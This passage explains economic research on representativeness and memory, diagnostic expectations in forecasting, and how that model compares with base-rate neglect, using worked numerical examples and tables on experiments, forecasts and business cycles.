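The experiments in *Memory and Representativeness* use abstract images to remove such outside influences. In Study 1, 790 participants in Cologne and Milan saw 50 images one after another. Ten were orange numbers, 15 were blue numbers, and the other 25 were grey shapes for some participants and blue words for the rest. When asked for the likely colour of a randomly chosen number, 31% of those who had seen grey shapes said orange, compared with 52% of those who had seen blue words. The correct probability that a number was orange was 40%, but the median estimate was 43% in the grey-shapes group and 50% in the blue-words group.

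Participants who had seen blue words also recalled about two fewer blue numbers, as interference predicts. For 87% of participants, the colour they called more likely was consistent with the numbers they later said they recalled. Participants may have adjusted those numbers to agree with the answer they had just given, which weakens this evidence.

In Study 2, Bordalo and colleagues replaced some blue words with orange ones, which should make orange numbers harder to recall. Among 1,738 online participants, the share answering "orange" fell from 54% with no orange words to 31% with 22. The share did not differ significantly among the versions with 1, 3, 6 and 10 orange words.

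Study 3 addresses the objection that the extra images changed what people noticed, not what they later recalled. All 647 participants saw the same mixture of images, in which every orange number was large, every blue number was small, and every word was both blue and large. Some were then asked which colour a number was more likely to be, and 40% wrongly said orange. Others were asked which size was more likely, and only 17% wrongly said large. Differences in attention can't explain the gap, because the orange numbers and the large numbers were the same ten images and participants did not know which question was coming. The colour question made blue words interfere with recall of blue numbers, while the size question made large words interfere with recall of large numbers.

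The model's fitted values are less favourable to the ratio rule. Bordalo and colleagues estimate γ at 0.07 and α at 0.66, whereas the ratio rule would need α to be 1.07. An α below one pulls all estimates towards equal shares, which helps explain why nearly a third of participants made the error even with grey shapes. The constant c also matters, because without it the ratio for orange is infinite when no word is orange, and the rule predicts that people will believe every number was orange, however small θ is.

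The version with one orange word and 24 blue ones avoids infinite ratios. With θ = 1, the ratio rule predicts a believed orange share of 91%. Laboratory participants estimated about 48%, which corresponds to a θ of roughly 0.12. Even this value overstates the effect of representativeness, because it also includes the general tendency to report shares closer to equal.

### Outcomes that nobody mentions

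*Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to explain why people overestimate some rare events and ignore others. The researchers assume that people search memory separately for each possibility that a question names. Someone asked to compare deaths from floods with deaths from all other causes easily thinks of floods, because floods resemble one another. "Other causes" is harder to search because it is so varied. It includes botulism, which probably won't come to mind because it is so unlike the typical cause of death. The same person might overestimate deaths from botulism if asked about them directly.

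To test whether memory produces the distortion, researchers showed students at Bocconi University 40 words, one at a time, and then asked them to estimate the chance that a word chosen at random from the list was an animal.

| Other words on the list | Participants | True share of animals | Average estimate | Animals among words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 244 | 20% | 22.5% | 40% |
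| Names | 244 | 40% | 41% | 54% |
| Unrelated words | 241 | 40% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Names, with men's and women's names asked about separately | 234 | 40% | 38.9% | 50% |

Replacing the names with unrelated words raised the estimate by almost 12 points, although the number of animals was the same. This effect is much larger than the error for rare animals in the first row. Asking separately about men's and women's names lowered the estimate by 2.1 points, since each question brought more names to mind.

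Bordalo and colleagues apply the idea to household saving. Unexpected bills have little in common, so people overlook them when planning a budget, yet the same people may overpay to insure against a specific disaster that a seller describes. The ratio rule does not produce this effect, because it assumes that people consider every possible outcome. A forecast could therefore omit a risk only because nobody raised it.

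The second addition is underreaction. In another experiment, with about 150 students in each of eight versions, half of 40 images were orange and half blue, and each was a word or a number. Participants estimated the chance that an orange image was a word. Let p be the share of words among the orange images and q the share among the blue ones. With equal numbers of each colour, the model predicts that people overestimate p when

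p + δq < (1 + δ) ÷ 2,

where δ, between zero and one, is the similarity that remains between two images after they differ in one feature. Overestimation therefore requires words to be fairly rare in the two groups taken together.

The results broadly followed this pattern. When 55% of orange images were words, participants overestimated that share if no blue images were words and underestimated it if all of them were. When 70% of orange images and 30% of blue ones were words, participants underestimated the orange share. The ratio rule instead predicts an overestimate, because orange was good evidence that an image was a word. Any positive θ gives an estimate above 70%, and θ = 1 gives 93%.

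Bordalo and colleagues present their memory model as a foundation for diagnostic expectations. Like diagnostic expectations, the model predicts overreaction to strong evidence, such as a firm's rapid earnings growth. But it also predicts underreaction to weaker evidence, such as a single good earnings report, when the outcome that evidence points to is already fairly likely. If the memory model is right, the ratio rule is an approximation that holds in some conditions and predicts the wrong direction of error in others.

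### Evidence and probability

People's sense of what is representative may be quite reasonable in itself. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, define it as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives

log O = log R + log Q,

so log R is exactly what the evidence adds to a person's earlier belief. It measures the strength of the evidence, whatever that belief was.

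A fair coin is as likely to give five heads in a row as any particular mixed sequence, but the mixed sequence seems more representative of a fair coin. Tenenbaum and Griffiths show that this makes sense if the coin might not be fair. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is fair, a 5% chance that it has two heads and a 5% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time. As evidence for a fair coin, measured by the log of a likelihood ratio, five heads score −2.85 and a particular sequence of three heads and two tails scores +0.59. Ratings by 278 students of how representative various sequences were had a correlation of 0.94 with this measure and 0.92 with a model based on similarity. On a second set of judgements, about mammals, the best similarity model had the higher correlation (0.88 against 0.80), but the difference wasn't significant. We can't tell from these data whether people compute a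 ratio or judge resemblance.

This account and the memory experiments are compatible because they concern different questions. In the T-shirt experiment, a green shirt proves that a child is a girl when no boy wears green. Someone who strongly associates green with the girls has learned something true and useful, and is wrong only if they conclude that most girls wear green. The experiment provides some evidence that people do draw this conclusion. Similarly, an analyst can be right that surging sales are strong evidence of a successful firm and still overestimate the probability of success.

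### Recognition instead of recall

Kahana, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Associative learning and representativeness*, accept the experimental findings but call diagnostic expectations "ad hoc", and derive the distortion from a different theory of memory. In their account, people judge whether two features belong together, much as they would recognise a familiar pair, rather than recalling examples and counting them.

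According to the theory, a person stores each image together with a context, the state of mind in which they saw it. The word "number" brings back the contexts of all the numbers, and "orange" brings back those of all the orange images. The more these overlap, the more likely it seems that a number is orange:

overlap = orange numbers ÷ √(all orange images × all numbers).

In Study 1, the strength of the link between orange and numbers is 10 ÷ √(10 × 25) = 0.63, whatever the other images are. For blue, it is 15 ÷ √(15 × 25) = 0.77 when the other images are grey shapes, but 15 ÷ √(40 × 25) = 0.47 when they are blue words. The blue words therefore make the link weaker for blue than for orange.

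The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to choose γ, because the strength of the interference follows from how often the features occur. Kahana and colleagues need one parameter, for random variation between people, to fit the answers about the likelier colour in Studies 1 and 2. They describe the fit as excellent, which seems generous for Study 1, where the fitted model implies that 44% of participants should say orange with grey shapes and 58% with blue words, but only 31% and 52% did. The model fits better in Study 2, where it matches the 31% who said orange when 22 of the words were orange. It needs further assumptions to explain stated probabilities and the effect of unrelated words in *Memory and Probability*, an effect that Kahana and colleagues attribute to associations people had before the experiment.

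Kahana and colleagues also apply the theory to analysts. Most firms that grow slowly in the future also grew slowly in the past, so an analyst only weakly associates slow future growth with a fast-growing firm and expects too much of that firm. Diagnostic expectations predict the same error. The two theories differ more in what they imply about θ, the strength of the distortion. If Kahana and colleagues are right, θ depends on how common the outcomes are, so an estimate from one market may not apply in another.

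### What the experiments can show about forecasters

An experiment with a 15-second task can establish a cause, which the political surveys can't. The participants had no prior opinion about the shirts and earned money for accuracy, yet an irrelevant change in one group altered what they believed about the other. This makes similar distortions elsewhere more plausible. The experiment is poor evidence of their size, however, because the experimenters deliberately gave people too little time to memorise the groups and no record to consult.

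Professional forecasters have records, so an analyst can look up how often fast-growing firms keep growing. The model in *Memory and Probability* leaves out such statistical information, and Bordalo and colleagues say that its counting rule suits one-off estimates but may fail in repeated ones, because people can learn that their recollections are selective. A forecaster who makes a new forecast every quarter and sees the results has many chances to learn this. Even with records of past profits, however, a forecaster must judge which past firms resemble the present one and which risks deserve a scenario, and selective memory could affect those judgments. Expertise alone is probably not enough protection, given how often internists made the conjunction error in their own field.

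The tasks also differ from forecasting in structure. Participants gave estimates only after seeing all the images, so the experiments contain no forecast revision and can't show whether anyone would revise too far. They also don't test theories in which forecasters remember too little of a series' past. The comparison group was a second set of images that participants had just seen, whereas in diagnostic expectations it is the information available earlier. Applying the results to forecasters means assuming that what someone expected last quarter interferes with this quarter's forecast as the blue words interfered with the blue numbers.

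## From stereotypes to forecasts

Bordalo and colleagues turned their theory of stereotypes into a theory of forecasting by replacing the two groups of people with two states of information. The group becomes the world given today's news, and the comparison group becomes the world as a rational forecaster expected it before that news. The traits become future outcomes, such as weak or strong growth next year. An outcome is now representative if the news has made it more likely, and the formula is otherwise the same:

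believed probability of x = Pr(x | news) × [Pr(x | news) ÷ Pr(x | no news)]^θ ÷ Z.

Suppose that good news about the economy changes the rational probabilities of weak, normal and strong growth as follows.

| | Weak | Normal | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After the news | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Believed after the news, θ = 1 | 6% | 42% | 52% |

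The last row comes from the same calculation as for Irish hair colour. Strong growth now seems more likely than not, although its true probability is 35%. The believed probability of normal growth falls, even though the news did not change its true probability, because strong growth takes up so much of the total.

As with stereotypes, people in the model have the true probabilities in memory, but the outcomes that the news makes more likely come to mind too often. They do not first work out the rational forecast and then add something to it. Bordalo and colleagues treat θ as fixed, although they allow that it might vary with how hard people try to remember.

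### Deriving the forecast

Most economic forecasts concern a number, such as growth or profit, that can take any value. Bordalo and colleagues assume that this number, measured from its long-run average, follows the rule

value today = b × value last period + shock.

Here b is persistence, between zero and one, and the shocks are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. F₁ is the rational forecast of next period's value before today's value is known, and F₂ is the rational forecast afterward. A shock today raises today's value by the size of the shock and next period's value by b times the shock, so the news, F₂ − F₁, is also b times the shock.

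After the news, the true probabilities of next period's value, x, form a bell curve centred on F₂. For the comparison, Bordalo and colleagues imagine that today's value had come out exactly as expected, which gives a bell curve of the same width centred on F₁. The height of a bell curve centred on F is proportional to exp[−(x − F)² ÷ 2σ²]. The formula raises the first curve to the power 1 + θ and multiplies it by the second raised to the power −θ. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the result is proportional to

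exp{−[(1 + θ)(x − F₂)² − θ(x − F₁)²] ÷ 2σ²}.

Expanding the squares inside the brackets gives (1 + θ) − θ = 1 as the coefficient of x², so the new curve is exactly as wide as the true one. The terms in x add up to −2x[(1 + θ)F₂ − θF₁]. Whatever remains does not contain x, and Z absorbs it. The expression therefore describes a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on (1 + θ)F₂ − θF₁, or

diagnostic forecast = F₂ + θ × (F₂ − F₁).

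The diagnostic forecast is the rational forecast plus θ times the news. Bordalo and colleagues prove this for forecasts any number of periods ahead, and a similar result holds for some other distributions. Muth's 1961 equation for biased forecasts has the same form, but representativeness implies that people give the latest shock too much weight, never too little.

The spread of beliefs stays unchanged because of how Bordalo and colleagues set up the comparison. A forecaster last period was less certain about next period's value than a forecaster is today, because two shocks lay ahead instead of one. Bordalo and colleagues leave out this extra uncertainty because it would distort the spread of beliefs as well as their average and make the model much harder to use.

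Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2024), in *Smooth Diagnostic Expectations*, put the earlier uncertainty back into the model. Since news usually reduces uncertainty, people in their version become overconfident, believing the range of likely outcomes to be narrower than it is. They also overreact less. With b = 0.8 and θ = 1, the one-period forecast overshoots by 0.44 times the news instead of 1 times, and the believed variance is 28% too low. The two-period forecast overshoots by 0.67 times the news, because today's shock resolves a smaller share of the uncertainty about more distant outcomes. The same θ therefore implies different errors in the two versions, so an estimate made with one can't simply be used in the other.

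### A worked example

Suppose persistence is 0.8, θ is 1, and the value has been at its long-run average of zero. A shock of +1 now raises it to 1.

| | One period ahead | Two periods ahead | Three periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational forecast before the shock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational forecast after the shock | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Diagnostic forecast after the shock | 1.60 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

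The diagnostic forecaster is right that the outlook has improved, but expects twice the true improvement at every horizon. Next period's value will average 0.8, so a forecast of 1.6 will be too high by 0.8 on average. This is overreaction as defined earlier, because the forecast was revised upward and the outcome then falls below it on average.

The size of the error depends on how persistent the quantity really is. The table below gives one-period-ahead forecasts after the same shock, and those of a naive forecaster who always expects the latest value to continue.

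| Persistence | Rational | Diagnostic, θ = 1 | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The naive forecaster does worst when shocks disappear at once and makes no systematic error when they last forever. The diagnostic forecaster shows the opposite pattern, because a shock that disappears at once contains no news about the future to exaggerate. In their 2022 review, Bordalo and colleagues cite surveys in which forecasters revise more when a series is more persistent. This fits the diagnostic model and counts against forecasting rules with fixed weights, but rational forecasters would also revise more, so it isn't evidence of overreaction.

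### Reversal without bad news

Suppose that nothing unexpected happens in the period after the +1 shock, and the value declines to 0.8. The rational forecast for the following period remains 0.64, but the diagnostic forecast falls by half, from 1.28 to 0.64. It falls without any bad news because the optimism came from the arrival of good news, and none has arrived since. In financial markets, a boom could therefore end while the economy is still doing as well as anyone could rationally have expected.

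A diagnostic forecast can fall after good news. If the second period brings a small positive shock of +0.2, the value stays at 1 and the rational forecast for the following period rises from 0.64 to 0.80. The diagnostic forecast is 0.80 plus news of 0.16, or 0.96, down from 1.28. It is still too high, as it always is after good news, but the forecaster has revised it downward when a rational forecaster would have revised upward. The kernel of truth therefore applies to the latest error, which always has the same sign as the latest news, but not to every revision, because a revision also removes the previous error.

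Two economies in the same condition can thus have very different diagnostic forecasts. Suppose both now have a value of 1, but one rose from zero and the other fell from 2.5 when a fall to only 2 was expected. The rational forecast for next period is 0.8 in both. The diagnostic forecast is 1.6 for the economy that improved and zero for the one that deteriorated.

Forecasters in the model don't anticipate these reversals. Someone who has just forecast 1.28 for two periods ahead expects, on average, to give the same forecast next period. An outside observer who knows the process would expect that next forecast to average 0.64. Bordalo and colleagues show that next period's diagnostic forecast will on average equal today's rational forecast, because the distortion is proportional to the news, which averages zero.

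The model counts the outcome of 0.8 as no news because it compares the outcome with what a rational forecaster expected, not with this forecaster's own forecast of 1.6. This is a little odd, since most people would call the outcome a disappointment. In the working paper, Bordalo and colleagues also consider a comparison with the forecaster's own earlier forecast, which would turn the optimism into pessimism after such a disappointment, and a comparison with more distant periods, which would make the optimism last longer. The sudden reversal after exactly one period therefore comes from the simplest version, but all the versions produce a reversal at some point.

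### Neglect of one tail

Shifting a bell curve to the right changes the probability of extreme outcomes proportionally much more than it changes the average. Bordalo and colleagues define a bad outcome as one more than two standard deviations below the rational forecast. Its true probability is 2.275%. If good news leads people to expect an average one standard deviation too high, the cutoff for a bad outcome is three standard deviations below what they expect, so they give such an outcome a probability of 0.135%, about one-seventeenth of the true figure.

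With θ = 1, an error of that size requires news that raises the rational forecast by one standard deviation. Such news lowers the true probability of the bad outcome from 15.9%, its value on the model's comparison curve, to 2.275%, but people act as if the risk had almost vanished. When persistence is 0.8, this takes a positive shock of 1.25 standard deviations, and shocks at least that large occur in about one period in ten.

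At the other end of the curve, people exaggerate the chance of extremely good outcomes. They give an outcome more than two standard deviations above the rational forecast a probability of 15.9%, when the correct figure is again 2.275%. This differs from an earlier model by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in which investors neglect unlikely events in general. In the diagnostic model, people overestimate even a very unlikely event if the news has made it more likely. After bad news the pattern reverses, and people who had neglected the risk of disaster begin to exaggerate it.

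Neglect of bad outcomes matters most to lenders, who lose money when borrowers default but gain nothing extra when borrowers do very well. This is why Bordalo and colleagues apply the model to credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. They add that people neglect the bad tail more when the economy is calm. If people overestimate the average by a fixed amount, that amount equals more standard deviations in a calm economy than in a volatile one. For example, doubling σ reduces an error of one standard deviation to half of one, which raises the believed probability of the bad outcome from 0.135% to 0.62%.

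This argument holds only for news of a given size. In the model, news comes from shocks that are smaller when σ is low. If σ halves, typical news also halves, and the typical error, measured in standard deviations, does not change. Calm conditions should therefore lead to more neglect only when the good news is large by the standards of the time.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

Many forecasts are about whether something will happen, such as a recession or a default, and a bell curve does not suit them. The 2017 paper does not work out this case. The derivation below applies the paper's formula to two outcomes, "yes" and "no", and is not a published result.

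Let p be the rational probability of "yes" after the news and p₀ the rational probability before it. The formula multiplies p by (p ÷ p₀)^θ and 1 − p by [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p₀)]^θ, and divides both by Z. Taking the ratio of the two results removes Z and gives the believed odds:

believed odds = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × {[p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]}^θ.

The expression in curly brackets is the rational odds after the news divided by the rational odds before it. By Bayes' rule, this is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, L. If Q stands for the odds before the news, the rational odds afterwards are Q × L, so

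believed odds = Q × L^(1 + θ).

A diagnostic forecaster with θ = 1 treats each piece of evidence as if it had arrived twice. Suppose new evidence should raise the probability of a recession from 10% to 20%. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, so the likelihood ratio L is 2.25. The diagnostic forecaster squares L to get 5.06 and multiplies the original odds by it, which gives odds of 0.56, or a probability of 36%. If no further evidence arrives, the forecaster's probability falls back to 20% in the next period.

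| Rational change | Believed probability, θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| 10% to 20% | 27% | 36% | 56% |
| 20% to 10% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% to 60% | 65% | 69% | 77% |
| 90% to 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

A probability can't go above 100%, so people can't overreact as much to good news when the rational probability is already close to that limit. Bianchi and colleagues plot the distortion for an event with an initial probability of 40% and find that it is greatest at intermediate values. With θ = 1, people overshoot most, by about 19 percentage points, when the rational probability rises to about 70%. When it rises to 95%, they overshoot by 5 points. In the bell-curve model, which has no such limit, the error keeps growing in proportion to the news.

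The bell-curve model also implies that diagnostic forecasts are right on average, but forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes need not be. In the earlier example, a disease affects 5% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. The comparison is now with the patient before the test, rather than with patients who test negative. With θ = 1, the believed probability of disease is 94% after a positive result and 0.06% after a negative one. About 9% of people test positive, so the average belief after testing is 8.8%, although only 5% of people are ill. The overestimate after a positive result outweighs the underestimate after a negative one because the belief can rise much further from 5% than it can fall.

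*Dissecting Mechanisms of Financial Crises* (2025) uses a two-outcome formula of this kind for beliefs about whether the economy has entered a state with frequent bank runs. In that model, diagnostic beliefs and rational beliefs that change as people learn both reproduce the broad pattern of credit booms and crises, so matching that pattern is weak evidence for overreaction.

### The contrast with base-rate neglect

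In the yes-or-no version, people make no mistake about what they knew before. The prior odds, Q, enter the formula at full weight, and the error is entirely in the evidence. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model the opposite error:

believed odds = Q^α × L, with α between zero and one.

In models of base-rate neglect, people use the evidence correctly but give too little weight to the prior odds, which they raise to a power α between zero and one. If α is zero, they ignore the prior odds, and if α is 0.5, they use the square root. In the recession example, someone with α = 0.5 replaces prior odds of 1/9 with 1/3, multiplies by 2.25 and arrives at a probability of 43%. The diagnostic forecaster's 36% is also too high, so we can't tell from a single forecast of this sort which theory is right.

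The theories disagree when evidence supports something that people already think likely. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and new evidence is slightly favourable, with L = 1.5. The rational probability rises to 93% and the diagnostic one to 95%. Someone with α = 0.5 reduces the prior odds from 9 to 3 before applying the evidence and ends up at 82%, so favourable evidence has lowered their estimate. Benjamin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the evidence is weak enough relative to the prior odds. For the same reason, a reassuring medical test can leave someone who neglects base rates more worried than before. A diagnostic forecaster who starts from the correct probability can't make this error, since L^(1 + θ) is above one whenever L is.

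When Bordalo and colleagues wrote about stereotypes in 2016, they knew of no experiment that tested this difference. But Benjamin and colleagues point out that a 1992 study by Dale Griffin and Tversky contains the relevant cases. Subjects had an incentive to be accurate and judged whether a coin was of a type that lands heads on 60% of spins or a type that does so on 40%. They knew the initial chance of each type and the number of heads in ten spins. The predictions below come from applying the two formulas to some of these cases.

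| Initial chance of the 60% coin | Heads in ten spins | Correct answer | Diagnostic, θ = 1 | Base-rate neglect, α = 0.5 | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10% | 10% | 25% | 23% |
| 10% | 6 | 20% | 36% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 6 | 69% | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 50% | 8 | 92% | 99% | 92% | 80% |
| 90% | 5 | 90% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 6 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 70% |
| 90% | 7 | 98% | 99.6% | 94% | 85% |

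Six heads with an initial chance of 10% repeats the recession example, and the median answer of 45% looks like strong overreaction. But subjects had already moved to 23% when the spins were evenly split and contained no information. With an initial chance of 90%, six or seven heads should have made them more confident, but the median answer fell below 90%. The diagnostic formula cannot produce any of these results for any θ. Base-rate neglect with α = 0.5 predicts the right direction for five and six heads, although its predicted drops from 90% are too small. For seven heads it predicts a rise to 94%, and only an α below about 0.26 would produce a fall. When the initial chance was 50%, which left no base rate to neglect, subjects reacted too little to the evidence. This contradicts the diagnostic formula, and base-rate neglect doesn't explain it either.

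Other experiments of this type give similar results. Benjamin and colleagues cite a review of eight studies in which subjects updated their beliefs several times. On average, subjects gave the evidence 0.53 times its correct weight and their previous belief 0.88 times its correct weight. The diagnostic formula requires a weight of 1 + θ on the evidence, which is at least one.

The formula also fails on the experiment with engineers and lawyers. It uses the prior odds in full, so for any θ it predicts that the two groups' believed odds will differ by the correct factor of 5.44, but the average answers imply a factor of only 1.2. Bordalo and colleagues list base-rate neglect among the errors that their account of representativeness explains, but the formula reproduces only one form of it, the exaggerated fear of a rare disease after a positive test.

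Even there, neglect of the base rate may be the simpler explanation. The working paper by Bordalo and colleagues cites a study that asked doctors how likely a patient who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, given a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The right answer is about 2%, but the average answer was 56% and the most common was 95%. If the test detects every case, the likelihood ratio L is 20, and the diagnostic formula with θ = 1 gives 29%. The formula needs a θ of about 1.4 to reach 56% and about 2.3 to reach 95%, whereas simply ignoring the base rate gives 95%.

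There are two reasonable defences of diagnostic expectations as a model of economic forecasts against these results. First, the model attributes the distortion to selective memory, but the subjects with the coins had every relevant number in front of them and did not have to remember anything. Someone forecasting a recession is not given the prior odds. Second, people may also respond too weakly to evidence for a separate reason, such as inattention, which would hide the effect of representativeness. Bianchi and colleagues add noisy attention to their version of the model to explain experiments in which people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. However, these defences make the model harder to test, and neither explains why uninformative spins would change anyone's mind.

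The two errors also have different effects over time. Suppose someone with α = 0.5 starts with no opinion about the coin, sees six heads in every batch of ten spins, and treats each new belief as the starting point for the next. This person never becomes more than 84% confident, because each update discounts all the earlier evidence again. A diagnostic forecaster exaggerates only the latest batch and eventually becomes certain, as a rational forecaster does. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that base-rate neglect makes beliefs change too much but leaves them too moderate on average.

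Researchers could use records of real forecasts to help distinguish diagnostic expectations from base-rate neglect by studying how forecasters respond to good news about outcomes they already expected. An analyst who gives a firm a 90% chance of meeting its profit target and then reads a mildly encouraging report should become slightly too confident under diagnostic expectations, but less confident than before under base-rate neglect. Surprising news about unlikely events is a poorer test because both theories predict that the analyst will raise the probability too far.

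## What the news is compared with

Representativeness is a ratio, so a diagnostic forecast depends not only on θ but also on the comparison group, which is the least settled part of the model. In their 2017 paper, Bordalo and colleagues use two comparisons for the same example, a patient who tests positive for a disease.

### One test result, two comparisons

In the earlier example, a disease affects 5% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. After a positive result, the correct probability of disease is 49%. In their introduction, Bordalo and colleagues compare people who test positive with people who test negative. Seven pages later, they compare people who test positive with people who have not taken the test, reasoning that not taking it represents an absence of new information.

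| Comparison group | Share who are sick | Ratio for "sick" | Ratio for "healthy" | Believed probability of disease, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested people | 5% | 9.7 | 0.54 | 94% |
| People who tested negative | 0.55% | 88 | 0.52 | 99% |

The two beliefs differ widely in odds, 17 to 1 and 162 to 1, and look similar as percentages only because neither can exceed 100%. The choice of comparison group also affects the θ a researcher would infer. A doctor who says 94% has a θ of 1 if she is comparing the patient with untested people, but only 0.56 if she is comparing the patient with those who tested negative.

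Either comparison seems reasonable, and the formula does not determine which one a doctor will make. For economic forecasts, Bordalo and colleagues chose the equivalent of the untested patient, but they add that what the news is compared with could instead change slowly and include more remote memories.

### Older comparisons

If the comparison is J periods old, the forecast becomes

diagnostic forecast = rational forecast now + θ × (rational forecast now − rational forecast J periods ago).

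The expression in brackets is all the news of the last J periods, so each piece of news distorts forecasts for J periods instead of one. The table below gives the forecast for the following period under four comparisons, using the earlier example with persistence of 0.8, θ = 1 and a single shock of +1 in period 1.

| Period | Rational | One period old | Four periods old | Average of the last four periods | Forecaster's own previous forecast |
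|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The choice of comparison matters only after period 1, because nobody knew of the shock before then. A forecaster who compares the news with information four periods old expects twice the correct amount until period 4, and then the optimism disappears all at once. If the comparison is with an average of the last four periods, the optimism fades gradually, so a sudden loss of confidence requires people to compare the news with information from a fairly specific date. Forecasters who compare the outlook with their own previous forecast swing between optimism and pessimism.

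An older comparison also lets optimism build up. After four shocks of +1 in a row, the rational forecast is 2.36. The diagnostic forecast is 3.16 if the comparison is one period old, because only the latest shock counts as news, and 4.72 if it is four periods old, because all four shocks count. The older comparison therefore fits a long boom better. But the theory does not specify how long a period is, so "last period" could mean last quarter or last year.

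Researchers have mostly chosen the lag that fits their data. *Diagnostic Business Cycles* (Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo, 2023) reports that earlier work by Bordalo and others used a lag of four quarters for professional forecasters and eleven quarters for expected stock returns.

### Forecasting one's own forecast

A rational forecaster who expected to raise her forecast next month would raise it now. Her forecast today therefore equals what she expects her forecast to be next month, a property economists call the law of iterated expectations. Bordalo and colleagues showed that diagnostic forecasts obey this law when forecasters compare news with what they expected one period earlier. Bianchi and colleagues proved that this is, in general, the only case in which they do.

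The example above shows why. After the shock in period 1, a diagnostic forecaster expects a value of 1.6 in period 2 and 1.28 in period 3. Suppose her comparison is two periods old and she knows how she makes forecasts. In period 2 she will still count the shock as news, so she will double the rational forecast for period 3. If the value in period 2 is 1.6, as she expects, the rational forecast will be 1.28 and hers will be 2.56. She therefore forecasts 1.28 for period 3 while expecting to forecast 2.56 one period later. With a comparison one period old, both forecasts would be 1.28.

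This inconsistency is a problem for economic models because the people in them make plans. A household might decide today how much to save next year, then save a different amount because its beliefs have changed in a way it could have foreseen.

Bianchi and colleagues deal with this by assuming that people are naive about their own bias and expect to forecast rationally from the next period on. The forecaster in the example then expects to say 1.28 in period 2, which agrees with her present forecast. She does say 1.28 on average, but only because two mistakes cancel out. She overestimates the period 2 value, which averages 0.8 rather than 1.6, and she does not foresee that she will double the rational forecast of 0.64.

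The alternative is to assume that people understand their bias and allow for it. In a three-period example, such a person foresees that she will overspend in the second period, so she spends more of an early windfall in the first to keep her consumption even. Bianchi and colleagues reject this assumption because it requires elaborate calculation from people who are supposed to be using a mental shortcut. The assumption also makes large models much harder to solve. Their psychological argument is persuasive for households but weaker for professional forecasters, who can look up how their past forecasts changed. Bianchi and colleagues mention that people could be partly aware of the bias, but modeling this would require another parameter.

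### When beliefs change the outcome

In the examples so far, people's beliefs had no effect on what they were forecasting. But producers who expect a high price will produce more, which lowers the price. The true price change that a diagnostic forecaster exaggerates therefore depends partly on the exaggeration.

L’Huillier, Singh and Yoo (2022), in *Incorporating Diagnostic Expectations into the New Keynesian Framework*, illustrate this with a market from Muth's 1961 paper, in which producers invest one period before they sell. Suppose that a supply shortage would by itself raise next period's price by 0.8, and that each unit of expected price increase brings forth enough extra supply to lower the price by one unit. If producers expect an increase of e, the actual increase is 0.8 − e. Rational producers expect 0.4, which is also what they get. Diagnostic producers with θ = 1 can't simply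 expect twice that. If they all expected 0.8, the extra supply would prevent any increase, and there would be nothing real to exaggerate. Their forecast must be twice the increase that actually follows from it:

e = 2 × (0.8 − e), so e = 0.53.

They invest too much, and the price rises by only 0.27.

The feedback limits the error in this market but enlarges it where optimism improves the outcome. Singh (2022), in *Discussion of Diagnostic Business Cycles*, gives an example in which economic activity equals 0.5 times the activity people expect for next period, plus 0.4 times last period's activity, plus a shock. His formulas imply the following path of activity after a one-period shock of +1, with θ = 1.

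| Comparison | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rational) | 1.38 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| One period old | 2.24 | 1.24 | 0.68 |
| Equal mix of one and two periods old | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.19 |

If activity did not depend on its own past, such a brief shock would carry no information about the future, and all three paths would be the same. Here the shock's effects last, so people can exaggerate them, and their optimism raises activity further. Comparing the news with an older reference point now increases even the initial response, because people who will still be optimistic next period will also be more active then.

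L'Huillier and colleagues warn that solutions of this kind can become explosive. In Singh's example, the response grows without limit as θ approaches 2.6 with the one-period comparison, or 1.5 with the mixture. Researchers therefore can't choose the comparison and θ independently.

### Business-cycle models

Saving creates a similar link between decisions and beliefs. A household that saves part of a windfall will be richer later, but a diagnostic household overestimates how much richer and so saves too little. In the last decision of the three-period example by Bianchi and colleagues, a rational household saves half of an unexpected gain in income, while a diagnostic one with θ = 1 saves a third.

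When the household compares its current situation with expectations it formed several periods ago, a single windfall can produce several cycles. The household overspends for a while, then finds that it has less capital than it had expected and cuts back too far. Its capital then grows until it exceeds what the household expected during the lean period, and the household becomes optimistic again. None of this happens when the comparison is with last period's expectations, because the household already knew then how much capital it would have now.

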